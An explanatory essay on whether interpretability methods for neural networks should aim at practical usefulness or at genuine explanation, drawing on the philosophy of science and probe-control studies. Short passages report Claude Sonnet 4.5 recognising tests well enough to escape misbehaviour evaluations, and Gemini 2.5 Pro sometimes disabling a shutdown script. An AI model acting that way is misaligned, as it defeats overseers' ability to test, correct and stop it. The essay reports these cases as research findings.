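# Utility versus understanding as the goal of explaining neural networks

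## Predicting, controlling and explaining a neural network

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Mechanistic interpretability is the subfield that looks for the answer in a network's internal parts and what they do. Its researchers disagree about what counts as success. Some judge a method by its usefulness, meaning how much it improves a result that someone wants for reasons other than explaining the network, such as catching a chatbot in a lie. Others want an explanation, which is an account of why the network behaves as it does and can be true or false. Someone who grasps such an account and can reason with it about new cases has understanding.

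People can predict or control a neural network without being able to explain it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) mentions image models that identify fish partly by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. Suppose a network always does this. Anyone who has watched it label a thousand trophy photographs, in which fishermen hold up their catch, can predict that it will label the next one correctly. An engineer can change its behavior by training it further on other photographs until its scores improve. Neither needs to know about the fingers. Someone who does know can explain why the network succeeds on trophy photographs, and would expect it to have trouble with a fish lying by itself on ice.

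### Every number and no reasons

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it. Pixels or words go in, coded as numbers, and pass through a series of layers. A typical layer computes something like

h′ = σ(Wh + b)

where h is the list of numbers arriving at the layer, W and b are the adjustable numbers, σ is a simple rule such as "replace every negative number with zero", and h′ is the list that goes on to the next layer. The adjustable numbers are the weights. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same from one input to the next. The lists h and h′ are activations, the intermediate working, and they differ for every input. A neuron is, roughly, one place in such a list.

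Developers train a neural network's weights rather than writing them by hand. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, described training on the 80,000 Hours podcast as showing a flexible algorithm an enormous amount of data and, after each example, nudging it to be a bit more like that example next time. Developers design this process, but they don't need to know what method the network ends up using, and Sharkey and colleagues point out that they almost never know.

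Anyone who holds a trained network's weights can inspect every part of it. *Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 paper from the AI company Anthropic, says that its researchers know the network's mathematics exactly and can record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and try any input they like. But they lack an explanation of how the arithmetic produces the network's behaviour.

Even a small network can be hard to understand from its weights. Researchers trained one on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 9 + 5 = 2. A person would add the numbers and subtract twelve. The network had learned to represent numbers as positions around circles, using sines and cosines, and to add them by combining rotations. Sharkey and colleagues cite this as a strategy that researchers understood only in retrospect. Every weight was available as soon as training ended, but nobody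 could have learned from any single weight that the network was using rotations.

Reading the neurons one at a time mostly doesn't help either, because many of them respond to several unrelated things. In a toy example from the blog Astral Codex Ten, neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread", so neuron 1 has no meaning of its own. A code like this would let a network represent far more concepts than it has neurons, an idea researchers call superposition. Superposition is still a hypothesis about large language models, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

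### What each tool returns

Researchers have a fairly small set of tools for predicting, controlling and explaining neural networks, and it helps to ask what a person gets from using each one.

A **probe** is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property off a network's activations. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a network of three neurons whose average activations, on texts about cats, are [0.8, 0, 0.35]. A probe can treat that list as a direction and score a new text by multiplying the text's activations by it entry by entry and adding the results. Activations of [0.7, 0.1, 0.4] score 0.56 + 0 + 0.14 = 0.70, while [0.1, 0.9, 0] score only 0.08. A cut-off between those scores turns them into the labels "cat" and "not cat". Real probes work the same way, but on lists of thousands of numbers, and they usually learn the direction from labelled examples. The label shows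 that the activations contain the information, but not whether the network uses it.

**Steering** changes a network's output by adding a direction like the one above to the activations, or subtracting it, while the network is running. Subtracting the cat direction from [0.7, 0.1, 0.4] leaves [−0.1, 0.1, 0.05]. The later layers then use these new values, and the resulting text may mention cats less.

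**Fine-tuning** is further training on examples chosen to shift a model's behaviour. It gives the developer new weights and perhaps better scores, but doesn't explain what changed inside the model or why the change helped.

In an **ablation**, the researcher removes or neutralises an internal part of the network, for example by setting the first neuron to zero, and measures how the network's behaviour changes. This provides evidence about causes, which a probe alone cannot. However, the evidence covers only the inputs the researcher tried, and another part of the network may take over the function of the missing one.

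A **sparse autoencoder**, or SAE, returns a list of candidate features. It is a second, smaller model that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few items from a long list:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction on the list, and each z is how strongly that direction is present. In the standard version, training penalises the gap between h and its rewritten version. It also penalises the total size of the z's, which pushes most of them to zero. Researchers hope that each remaining direction has one meaning. The directions have no names, so a person or a language model looks at the passages that activate a direction most strongly and guesses what they have in common.

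Barez and colleagues report that many of these candidate features may play no causal part in the network's behaviour, or may be illusory. There is also some doubt about how much sparse autoencoders add. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the plain neurons in one common type of layer give as sparse a description as the autoencoders do.

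An **activation reader** is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. It often starts as a copy of that model.

A **circuit** is a small set of connected parts inside a network, proposed as the mechanism for one behaviour. The best-known example explains why a language model tends to predict C when a text contains A B C and later A B again. In a small two-layer model, researchers traced this to two kinds of attention head, the components that move information between positions in a text. A head in the first layer copies information about each token (a word or piece of a word) to the next position, so the position of C also records that B came before it. At the second B, a head in the second layer matches the current token to that record, which locates C, and raises the probability of C.

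An account like this can be an explanation because it gives a reason for the prediction and lets a person who has followed it work out new cases. For example, the same heads should continue A B D A B with D, and ablating the first-layer head should break the behaviour. The account could also be wrong or incomplete. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically accounts for 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

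### Looking inside without explaining

People who work with a network's internals are not always trying to explain it, though the field's vocabulary suggests that they are. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) found four uses of "mechanistic" in the field. The strictest requires a causal claim, a looser one covers any exploration of the internals, and another refers to a cultural movement.

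In December 2025 Nanda's team, then moving from full reverse-engineering towards more practical work, distinguished working with a model's internals from trying to understand the model. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the same week, Nanda (2025) values work with internals even when interpretability is not its purpose, and deep investigation of a model even when it doesn't examine the internals. This gives four kinds of work, depending on whether the work uses internals and whether it aims to understand the model.

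| | Aims at understanding | Aims at something else |
|---|---|---|
| **Uses internals** | Tracing how Claude chooses its rhymes | Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 so that tests stop looking like tests to it |
| **Does not use internals** | Reading Gemini's written reasoning to learn why it blocked a shutdown | Fine-tuning a chatbot on answers that people prefer |

Anthropic's *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* reports that when Claude, the company's language model, writes poetry, it chooses possible rhyming words in advance and then writes the line to reach them. The researchers examined the model's internals to learn how it does something, and their result is a claim about how it writes rhymes.

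The steering example uses internals just as directly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had misbehaved in 0% of Anthropic's tests for misbehaviour, because it had become much better at telling when it was being tested. According to Nanda, the researchers took the difference in activations between a prompt like "you're in a test" and one like "you are talking to a real user", and subtracted it. This made the tests informative again. The method did not require knowing how the model recognises a test, which remained largely unexplained.

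For the opposite case, Nanda's team looked at a model that seemed to be acting to preserve itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro was given a series of maths problems and warned that it would be shut down before the end, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The team read the model's written reasoning and hypothesised that Gemini had two instructions that it could not both follow. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model complied every time. The team formed and tested this explanation without looking at the model's activations.

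The table sorts projects by what they use and what they are for. It doesn't sort tools, because the same probe can be used as an alarm in a product or as the first step in studying how a model represents harm. It also doesn't show how projects turned out, since work that aims at understanding can produce a false explanation, and a quick fix occasionally leads to some understanding.

### Three questions that need separate answers

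Much of the argument over usefulness and understanding becomes easier to follow after splitting it into three questions:

- Is success on a task enough for an explanation?
- Can an explanation be verified without such success?
- Which of the two should research aim at?

Whether predicting or controlling a network is enough to explain it depends on what counts as an explanation. Steering Sonnet 4.5 worked, but Barez and colleagues think it did not fully explain the model's behaviour. More generally, they say that changing a behaviour by an intervention supports a much weaker claim than identifying the mechanism behind it. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to predict its behaviour or reach other practical goals with it, but only *by using knowledge about the mechanisms*. Fine-tuning by trial and error would therefore not qualify, however good the scores.

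*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes ways to check the evidence for an explanation without requiring the explanation to be of practical use. It recommends that researchers compare a finding with a null, meaning what the same method produces where there is nothing to find. They should also report whether the evidence favours one explanation or a whole family that fits equally well, and state how uncertain they are. The paper acknowledges that someone could still choose a set-up that favours their preferred explanation. Nanda puts more weight on objective tasks, arguing that researchers fool themselves very easily without them.

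Some of this disagreement is about the word "success". Suppose a researcher uses an explanation to predict that silencing a certain neuron will change the next word from "Paris" to "Rome", and it does. The explanation has passed a test, but the result is not useful by the definition above, because nobody wanted "Rome". Someone can therefore require explanations to pass tests of this kind without requiring them to improve a lie detector.

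Which goal to aim for is a question of priorities, and the answer depends on things like how much time there is and what else the same researchers could be doing. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) proposes that the field judge its work by what explanations enable people to do, as well as by how well they explain. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, the blogger yogesh worries that when a field uses both standards, the practical one displaces the other, and tells researchers to commit to one.

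An answer to one of these questions mostly leaves the others open. Success might be sufficient for an explanation, necessary for one, both, or neither. Nanda thinks it isn't sufficient, strongly prefers to check insights against tasks, and aims at usefulness. A colleague could agree with him on the first two points but aim for full understanding, and treat practical tasks as tests her explanations have to pass. Another might share Nanda's aim and think that nulls and ablations verify explanations perfectly well, but doubt that verified explanations are what people most need this year.

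The question of what counts as an explanation is not entirely independent of the question of what research should aim for. If someone thinks an explanation is nothing more than reliable prediction and control, the choice between utility and understanding matters much less to them, though they still have to choose between doing well on one task and doing well across many. Anyone else needs a further premise about what research is for to get from "this steering vector explains nothing" to "nobody should work on steering", or from "explanations need testing on tasks" to "the tasks are what matters".

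## How philosophers of science tell explanation from prediction

In 1948, Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim set out a precise theory in which explaining an event and predicting it differ only in timing. Most philosophers of science had abandoned the theory by the late 1960s, but their reasons for rejecting it are still the best guide to what an explanation has that a good forecast may lack.

### Explanation as deduction from laws

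*Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) starts with the example of a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops briefly and then rises. It drops because the heat reaches the glass tube first, so the glass expands and leaves more room inside. It rises once the heat reaches the mercury, which expands much more than glass.

This account contains statements of two kinds. Some describe conditions that held at the time: the tube was glass, it had mercury in it, the water was hot. Others are general laws about how glass and mercury expand and how slowly glass conducts heat. Writing C for a condition, L for a law and E for the description of the event, the pattern is

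C₁, …, Cₖ together with L₁, …, Lᵣ logically entail E.

Philosophers call this the deductive-nomological model, from the Greek word for law. Hempel and Oppenheim set four requirements. E must follow logically from the premises. The premises must include at least one law that the deduction needs. They must be testable, at least in principle, by experiment or observation, and they must be true. Hempel and Oppenheim considered requiring only strong evidence for the premises, but then a correct explanation could stop being correct when new evidence came in. They thought it more sensible to conclude that it had never been correct.

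Laws can be explained in the same way. Galileo's law of falling bodies, for example, follows from Newton's laws and the mass and radius of the earth.

Hempel and Oppenheim held that the difference between explanation and prediction is only "of a pragmatic character". The same derivation is an explanation if people already know that an event happened and find the premises afterwards, and a prediction if they derive the event beforehand. They also held that an explanation is not fully adequate unless someone who had its premises in time could have used them to predict the event. By this standard, many everyday explanations are incomplete. For example, "The car overturned because a tyre blew out at high speed" gives neither the laws nor enough of the conditions to predict the accident.

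Later philosophers named this the symmetry thesis and criticized it in two ways, as Douglas recounts in *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* (2009). Some looked for explanations that could not have been predictions. Michael Scriven argued that evolutionary biology explains without predicting, and Norwood Russell Hanson argued that quantum mechanics explains single events that no one can use it to predict. Others looked for predictions that explain nothing. Their examples matter more here because the dispute about neural networks is largely about whether a method explains anything just by getting the right answers.

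### The flagpole and the barometer

A flagpole 10 metres high stands on level ground, with the sun 45 degrees above the horizon. Light travels in straight lines, so the pole, its shadow and the ray that grazes the top of the pole form a right-angled triangle, and

shadow = height ÷ tan(angle of the sun).

The tangent of 45 degrees is 1, so the shadow is 10 metres long. This derivation meets all four requirements and is a good explanation of the shadow's length.

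But the same equation also gives

height = shadow × tan(angle of the sun),

and so a height of 10 metres. The premises are still true, the law is the same, and the deduction is just as valid. A surveyor could use it to measure a pole she can't climb. Yet the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is 10 metres high. Presumably somebody ordered a ten-metre pole. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, give the usual diagnosis, which is that the model confuses what one can derive with the direction in which an explanation runs.

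The barometer example raises a different problem. Suppose that a storm follows whenever the reading falls sharply, and that the reading fell sharply this morning. We can deduce that there will be a storm, which is a useful forecast, but the barometer has nothing to do with why the storm comes. A drop in air pressure lowers the reading and also helps bring on the storm. As Siegel and Craver (2023) point out in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, the storm would happen even if someone pulverised every barometer.

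A barometer that never failed would forecast better than a real one, but it would explain no better. This weakens a possible defense of Hempel and Oppenheim, that the barometer rule is not a law because it has exceptions. That defense also doesn't apply to the flagpole example, where the geometry has no exceptions.

### What would change under an intervention

In his 2003 book *Making Things Happen*, James Woodward deals with these cases by asking what would happen to one thing if someone changed another. Roughly, on his interventionist account, the height of the pole helps to explain the length of the shadow because an intervention on the height would change the shadow. The intervention has to be "ideal", meaning that it leaves everything else as it is, so any effect on the shadow comes through the height.

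If a workman adds two metres to the pole, the shadow grows to 12 metres. If he instead waits for the sun to sink to 30 degrees, the shadow grows to about 17.3 metres, but the pole is still 10 metres high. He could also shorten the shadow by lighting part of it with a lamp, which wouldn't change the pole either. Similarly, pushing the barometer's needle down by hand doesn't bring a storm.

Siegel and Craver apply the account to a case where a simple law does explain something. Anna heats a balloon with a hair dryer until it pops. The ideal gas law is

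pV = nRT,

where p is the pressure of the gas, V its volume, n the amount of it, T its temperature above absolute zero, and R a constant. Warming the gas from 20 to 60 degrees Celsius takes T from 293 to 333, so if the pressure stays about the same, the volume grows by about 14 per cent. With the law, Anna can work out what would have happened if she had stopped at 40 degrees, or used a cooler dryer. Woodward calls these what-if-things-had-been-different questions. According to Craver, in *When mechanistic models explain* (2006), deeper explanations answer more of them, because they cover a wider range of circumstances.

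A forecast only has to be right about cases as they turn up, while an interventionist explanation also has to be right about cases that somebody brings about. This is harder because interfering with a system often breaks the correlations that made forecasting easy. However, the extra demand is partly a matter of prediction. "If you lengthen the pole, the shadow will lengthen" is a conditional forecast that someone can test by lengthening the pole. So a person who is suspicious of talk about explanation could accept much of Woodward's account and simply regard explanations as a source of harder and more useful predictions.

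### Parts, activities and organisation

The gas law helps to explain why a balloon popped, but not why gases obey the law. To explain that, a physicist would describe how molecules move. Siegel and Craver distinguish two ways to explain the same thing, "from before and from within". For example, one could explain why kidneys regulate the concentration of the blood by describing how kidneys evolved, or how the parts of a kidney work together now to do it.

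Craver and other philosophers who call themselves mechanists are mainly concerned with explaining a system's behaviour by what is inside it. They hold that such an explanation describes a mechanism: the system's parts, what they do, and how they are organised to produce the behaviour. A model that captures only the behaviour is a phenomenal model, however well it fits the data.

Craver's examples include Balmer's formula for the colours of light that hydrogen gives off:

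λ = 3645.6 × n² ÷ (n² − 4).

Here λ is the wavelength in ångströms, or tenths of a nanometre. Putting n = 3 gives 6562, a red line at about 656 nanometres, and n = 4 gives a blue-green one at about 486. The formula is very accurate, but it doesn't explain why hydrogen produces those lines and not others, since nothing in it describes the inside of the atom. Ptolemy's model of the heavens has the same limitation. Astronomers could use its circles upon circles to find a planet in the night sky, but nobody now thinks the circles explain why planets move.

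Scientists sometimes apply this distinction to their own work. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the electrical pulse that travels along a squid nerve fibre. They derived the equations partly from laws of physics and chemistry, and other researchers could use them to work out electrical properties of many kinds of neuron in many species. The equations come close to meeting the deductive-nomological model's criteria for an explanation, but Hodgkin and Huxley insisted that they had not explained the pulse. According to Craver, researchers explained it gradually, as they discovered the details of the underlying mechanism.

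Kaplan and Craver, in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (2011), turned the idea into a requirement. A model in neuroscience explains a phenomenon, rather than merely redescribing it, only if elements of the model plausibly map onto elements of the mechanism. Siegel and Craver add that the mapping need not cover every detail and that more detail doesn't automatically improve an explanation.

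The model also has to map onto the mechanism the system actually uses. A slide rule multiplies by adding logarithms, which gives the right products, but most people don't multiply that way in their heads. Craver calls a conjecture about how a system might work a how-possibly model, and an account of how it does work a how-actually model. He also warns about filler terms, such as "encode", "process" and "represent". These are harmless as placeholders for something researchers still have to find out, but researchers who forget that they are placeholders have "only an illusion of understanding".

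For a mechanist, two models can make identical predictions about a system's behaviour while only one of them explains it. Craver argues that this difference matters in practice. Explanations are more useful for control, he says, because a person who knows why a regularity holds also has some idea of when it will stop holding.

He cites indirect evidence from experiments by the psychologist Daniel Povinelli, in which chimpanzees used a stick to get a peanut out of a clear tube with a trap in the bottom. Only three of the seven learned to put the stick in at the end further from the peanut, which kept the peanut away from the trap. When Povinelli turned the tube over, so that the trap was on top and harmless, those three kept following the same rule. They had apparently learned what worked without learning what the trap did. But the rule still works with the tube upside down, so this test doesn't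 show that they lost any peanuts by not understanding the trap.

Craver's defence also makes the value of mechanistic explanation depend partly on the particular case. If a phenomenal model gave better control of a system than any available account of its parts, his argument would be no reason to prefer the account of the parts. Anyone who still preferred it would have to value it for something other than control.

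Other philosophers doubt that every explanation needs a mechanism. In *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, Ross uses a mathematical model to argue that some explanations in neuroscience don't fit Kaplan and Craver's requirement. Douglas repeats an example from Peter Lipton that doesn't fit a causal account either. If someone throws a bundle of sticks in the air and photographs them, more will be close to horizontal than to vertical, because there are more ways for a stick to be nearly horizontal. That seems to be a complete explanation, even though it doesn't include what pushed any stick where. The mechanists' requirement is therefore most convincing for questions about how a complex system does what it does, which are the questions they mostly discuss.

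People ask this kind of question about neural networks. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) hold in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that mechanistic interpretability aims at mechanistic explanation in this sense, though they doubt that a network has a single correct division into parts.

### Understanding as an ability

Hempel didn't think philosophers needed to say much about understanding. He wrote in 1965 that an explanation lets people understand an event by showing that, given the laws and the circumstances, it was to be expected. He regarded anything beyond this as a matter of psychology.

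Henk de Regt has given the most influential reply. Chirimuuta (2020), in *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*, describes his view, which he developed partly with Dennis Dieks. De Regt and Dieks imagine an oracle that correctly answers every question about what will be observed but gives no idea of how it reaches its answers. They deny that the oracle would count as a scientific theory, because scientists want to grasp how the predictions come about and to have a feel for what the theory implies in a concrete situation.

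By De Regt's test, a theory is intelligible to a group of scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without doing exact calculations. Someone who finds the gas law intelligible can tell immediately, without knowing the car's temperature, that the pressure in a sealed can will rise in a hot car and that letting some gas out will lower it. Someone else might get the right answer every time by putting numbers into pV = nRT but have no such sense of what to expect.

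On this view, understanding is a skill, and it depends on the person as well as the theory. The same equations can be intelligible to a physicist and opaque to her students. Scientists need this skill to apply a theory to anything new, so understanding is more than a pleasant feeling that comes with knowledge.

A person can know what something is supposed to do without knowing how it does it. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, call this functional understanding, after Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld. Most people understand a thermostat this way. They know it is meant to keep the room at a steady temperature, and from that they can predict quite a lot, such as that the heating will come on if somebody opens a window in January. They couldn't say what would happen if a particular wire came loose. Functional understanding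 is real and often sufficient, but it is easy to mistake for understanding how something works. Siegel and Craver mock the explanation that a sleeping pill works because it has a "dormitive virtue", and they think it no better to say that the hippocampus, a part of the brain, encodes memories because that is its function.

Philosophers also disagree about whether understanding requires truth. Factivists hold that a person understands why something happens only if she has the relevant true beliefs about it. Without this requirement, an ancient astronomer who could reason fluently with Ptolemy's circles would count as having understood why the planets move, but it is natural to say that he only thought he did.

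Non-factivists, including de Regt, reply that scientists constantly gain understanding from models they know to be partly false, such as the ideal gas law, which no real gas obeys exactly. They argue that nature is too complicated for people to take in whole. A model that reproduced every feature of the brain would be as hard to follow as the brain itself, so anyone who wants to understand the brain has to simplify and sometimes distort it.

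Part of this disagreement seems to depend on which falsehoods are involved. A factivist can allow that the gas law is false in detail, as long as it is right about what matters for the question being asked. The two sides have more trouble agreeing about a model whose central assumptions are wrong.

### Decoding movement from the brain

Chirimuuta's own case is about models of this kind. Paralysed people may be able to move a cursor or a robotic arm using electrodes in the motor cortex, the part of the brain most directly involved in movement. The electrodes record neurons firing, and a program called a decoder turns the recordings into a movement. She compares three sorts of decoder.

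The oldest decoder, the population vector algorithm, dates from 1986. It assumes that each neuron fires most when the person intends to move in that neuron's preferred direction, and that its firing falls off along a cosine curve as the intended direction turns away from the preferred one. The decoder draws an arrow for each neuron in its preferred direction, with a length that increases with its firing rate, and adds the arrows together. If a neuron that prefers "down" has an arrow of length 30 and a neuron that prefers "left" has one of length 10, the sum points about 18 degrees left of straight down. The algorithm also assumes that preferred directions are spread evenly across the neurons. Both assumptions are false, though in real-time use something compensates for the error from the second.

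Decoders based on the Kalman filter, which Wu and colleagues introduced to this field in 2006, still assume a linear relationship between firing and movement. They combine each new recording with a running estimate of where the movement is going, so the cursor jitters less. Human trials were using these decoders when Chirimuuta wrote.

Krishna Shenoy's group trained a recurrent neural network, a network with feedback loops, to link neural recordings with intended movements, without specifying what the neurons represent. It got users to their targets faster than a Kalman filter did, and in later work it also handled day-to-day changes in neurons' responses better. It had not yet been shown to work in human trials of everyday tasks.

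The network predicts best of the three but does worst on de Regt's test. With the population vector algorithm, a researcher can tell without any calculation that if the "left" neuron fired faster, the movement would swing to the left. Even the people who built the network can't say anything comparable about it. Chirimuuta finds the same pattern in research on vision, where networks trained on neurons' responses to patterns like the snow on an untuned television predicted responses to natural scenes fairly well, something the older, simpler models could not do.

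She thinks this trade-off between prediction and understanding is permanent in this area of neuroscience. Researchers might some day extract the exact function a trained network computes, but that function would be nonlinear and have a great many terms, so nobody could look at it and see what would happen if one of them changed. She expects the trade-off where a system is full of complicated dependencies and people need predictions that work outside the laboratory, but she doesn't claim that it holds everywhere in science.

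The trained networks are hard to classify under the accounts of explanation above. They don't meet the mechanists' requirement, since nobody intends their parts to correspond to parts of the brain, but Chirimuuta says that the older models don't meet it either. It is less clear whether they meet Woodward's. Researchers can use a network that generalises well to predict how a neuron would have responded to a different image, and so to answer what-if-things-had-been-different questions. Chirimuuta leaves open whether this is enough, or whether an explanation must also show someone how the response depends on the image. If correct answers are enough, an oracle could count as explanatory too. Her own complaint is that researchers can use the networks to predict responses but not to understand why they occur, and in particular not to say why neurons would compute this function rather than another.

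One can accept everything Chirimuuta reports about the decoders and still doubt that there is a trade-off. The older models are easy to reason with but false about the neurons, so a factivist would say they gave researchers little understanding of the motor cortex. If so, little understanding is lost by replacing them with a network. Chirimuuta sees this objection but concludes instead that the trade-off is a reason to stop requiring truth for understanding. This will persuade people who already felt that the older models provided understanding, but it gives others little reason to agree.

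Chirimuuta disagrees with Oh and Jin about what researchers could learn about the brain if they were able to read the network. Chirimuuta finds it reasonable to assume that a more accurate predictor is closer to the computation that the neurons perform. Oh and Jin deny that this follows, because a model can reliably track a system's outputs without sharing its structure. A perfectly faithful account of such a model would explain only the model, and researchers would need other evidence, such as experiments on the brain itself, to learn about the brain. If Oh and Jin are right, understanding the decoder doesn't guarantee any progress in understanding the motor cortex.

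### Why explanations still need predictions

Because of the counterexamples to the symmetry thesis, many philosophers came to discuss explanation with hardly any mention of prediction. Douglas thinks this went too far. When Hempel reprinted the 1948 paper in 1965, he left out a paragraph saying that explanation matters because it lets people anticipate events and, to some extent, control them. Douglas wants to recover that idea without the claim that explanations and predictions have the same logical form.

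Laplace's demon is an imaginary being that knows every fact and can predict everything. The philosopher Wesley Salmon argued in 1978 that people with the demon's powers would still want explanations, but he later wrote that the demon would have no occasion to ask why. Douglas responds that humans, unlike the demon, can't hold the whole world in their heads because it is too complicated. Explanations organise it so that we can work out what our theories imply in new situations. These implications are predictions, which we can then test.

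Explanations need checking because feeling that one understands something is poor evidence of being right. Douglas cites J. D. Trout's argument that this feeling can come from overconfidence and hindsight. A successful prediction is better evidence, and Douglas, following Lipton, thinks it is also better evidence than an explanation's fit with facts already known. A scientist who already knows the facts can adjust a theory to fit them, perhaps without noticing, but can't adjust it to fit a result she hasn't seen.

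Douglas describes a looser relationship than the symmetry thesis does. An explanation need not have made the event it explains predictable, but it must lead to some further prediction. Nobody could have forecast from the state of life in the age of the dinosaurs that humans would evolve, but evolutionary theory implies that nobody will find human fossils alongside those of *Tyrannosaurus rex*. This counts as a prediction even though it concerns the distant past, because whether a claim is a prediction depends on what the person making it knows at the time. Kipling's story of how the leopard got its spots isn't a scientific explanation because it leads to no such predictions, or to ones that fail immediately.

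A failed prediction can be informative too. Uranus strayed from the path that astronomers had calculated from Newton's laws because the conditions they had put into the calculation omitted a planet, Neptune. Mercury also strayed from its calculated path, but in that case the laws were at fault. Both times, the explanation gave astronomers a definite list of things that might be wrong and could be revised, which a bare record of the planets' past positions would not have done.

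Douglas's account also deals fairly well with the barometer. Someone who claims that falling barometers cause storms must also predict that breaking the barometers would prevent the storms, which it doesn't. Forecasts based on the barometer can keep succeeding even though the explanation is false, so the error shows up only when someone tests a prediction that depends on the causal claim. It therefore matters a great deal which predictions people test, and many correct ones may be no evidence at all that an explanation is true.

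Philosophers still disagree considerably over whether predicting something new and unexpected gives a theory special support, as Douglas and Magnus (2013) report in *State of the field*. Douglas holds that scientists must abandon an explanation once its predictions have clearly and widely failed, however much it seemed to explain. This is hard to reconcile with Chirimuuta's view. The simple models of visual neurons failed on natural images, and tests contradicted the assumptions behind the population vector algorithm, yet neuroscientists went on using models like these. Chirimuuta thinks they were entitled to, because a false model can be true enough for some purposes, including understanding.

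## The case that a method can succeed without explaining anything

An optimiser trains a probe by adjusting its weights until its answers match the labels, and fine-tunes a network by adjusting the network's own weights until the wanted behaviour appears. Only the score guides the search, so it can end with any weights that score well.

Critics conclude that success with these methods shows only that a solution exists. An accurate probe shows that some function the optimiser could find maps the activations to the labels. A successfully fine-tuned model shows that some setting of the weights produces the behaviour. Neither result explains why the original network behaves as it does.

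A probe can be accurate without explaining the network's behavior. It reads the activations at one layer, so its accuracy depends only on the calculations up to that layer. If a researcher replaced all the later layers with ones that always output the same word, the probe's score would not change. Its accuracy therefore can't show what the later layers do with the information, which is part of why the network behaves as it does.

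A model trained on a scientific task can also succeed without learning the expected mechanism. Posner and colleagues cite an experiment in which models trained on planetary orbits predicted them accurately but, as far as probing could tell, consistently failed to learn Newtonian mechanics. A probe trained to predict labels may likewise succeed without finding the network's reasons.

### A network with two hidden numbers

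Suppose that a network's hidden layer has only two activations, h₁ and h₂, each of which is either +1 or −1. The output is

sign(3h₁ + 0h₂),

so there are four possible cases.

| h₁ | h₂ | Output | Probe's reading of h₂ | Output with h₂ set to zero | Output after changing 3 to −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
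| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Let h₂ be +1 when the input text is in French. A probe can read this off perfectly, and a company could sell the probe as a French detector. Yet setting h₂ to zero changes no output, because the network multiplies h₂ by zero anyway.

Now suppose a developer wants the opposite outputs and fine-tunes the network until the 3 becomes −3. Every output reverses, so she succeeds completely. But she still doesn't know what h₁ represents. It might be whether the text is polite, or whether it mentions money.

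The probe can mislead in a worse way if h₁ and h₂ happen to agree on 95 of every 100 inputs. The French detector then also predicts the network's output 95 per cent of the time, and a researcher might naturally conclude that the network responds to French. But the detector predicts the output without explaining it, just as the barometer does with the weather.

The zero in this formula is easy to see, but in a large network the weights that determine whether a piece of information matters are spread over many layers, so researchers have to run experiments to find out whether it does.

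### Probes that learn nonsense

Researchers need to know that a probe's score reflects the network before they ask whether the network uses the information. A flexible enough probe might learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this with the language model ELMo. Their probes had to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For comparison, they also assigned each distinct word a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might always count as a past-tense verb. A probe can get these labels right only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

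| Probe | Real labels (% correct) | Random labels (% correct) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes scored too similarly on the real labels to choose between them. The large probe did nearly as well on the random labels as on the real ones, so its 97.3 per cent on the real labels is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. A second task was to find the word that each word depends on grammatically, and a probe of this kind scored 92.3 on the real answers and 93.0 on the random ones.

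Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity, and it can change what a researcher concludes about the network. Linear probes scored slightly higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second, 97.2 against 96.6, but they were more selective on the second layer, 31.4 against 26.0. Perhaps the first layer makes individual words easier to recognise.

A low difference removes a reason for confidence in the probe, but it doesn't show that the probe memorised the real labels too. The probe could have memorised the random labels because it had no alternative, and used grammatical information to predict the real ones. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) also raises some doubt about what the control measures, because it questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for learning random labels. Its own method, which reads properties off a model by prompting it, scored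 74.5 per cent on random parts of speech. This made it the least selective method in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, which contradicted the paper's other results.

Researchers still use controls like these and now tailor them to the specific shortcut that concerns them. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will work when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position and trained control probes on those. All 50 main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

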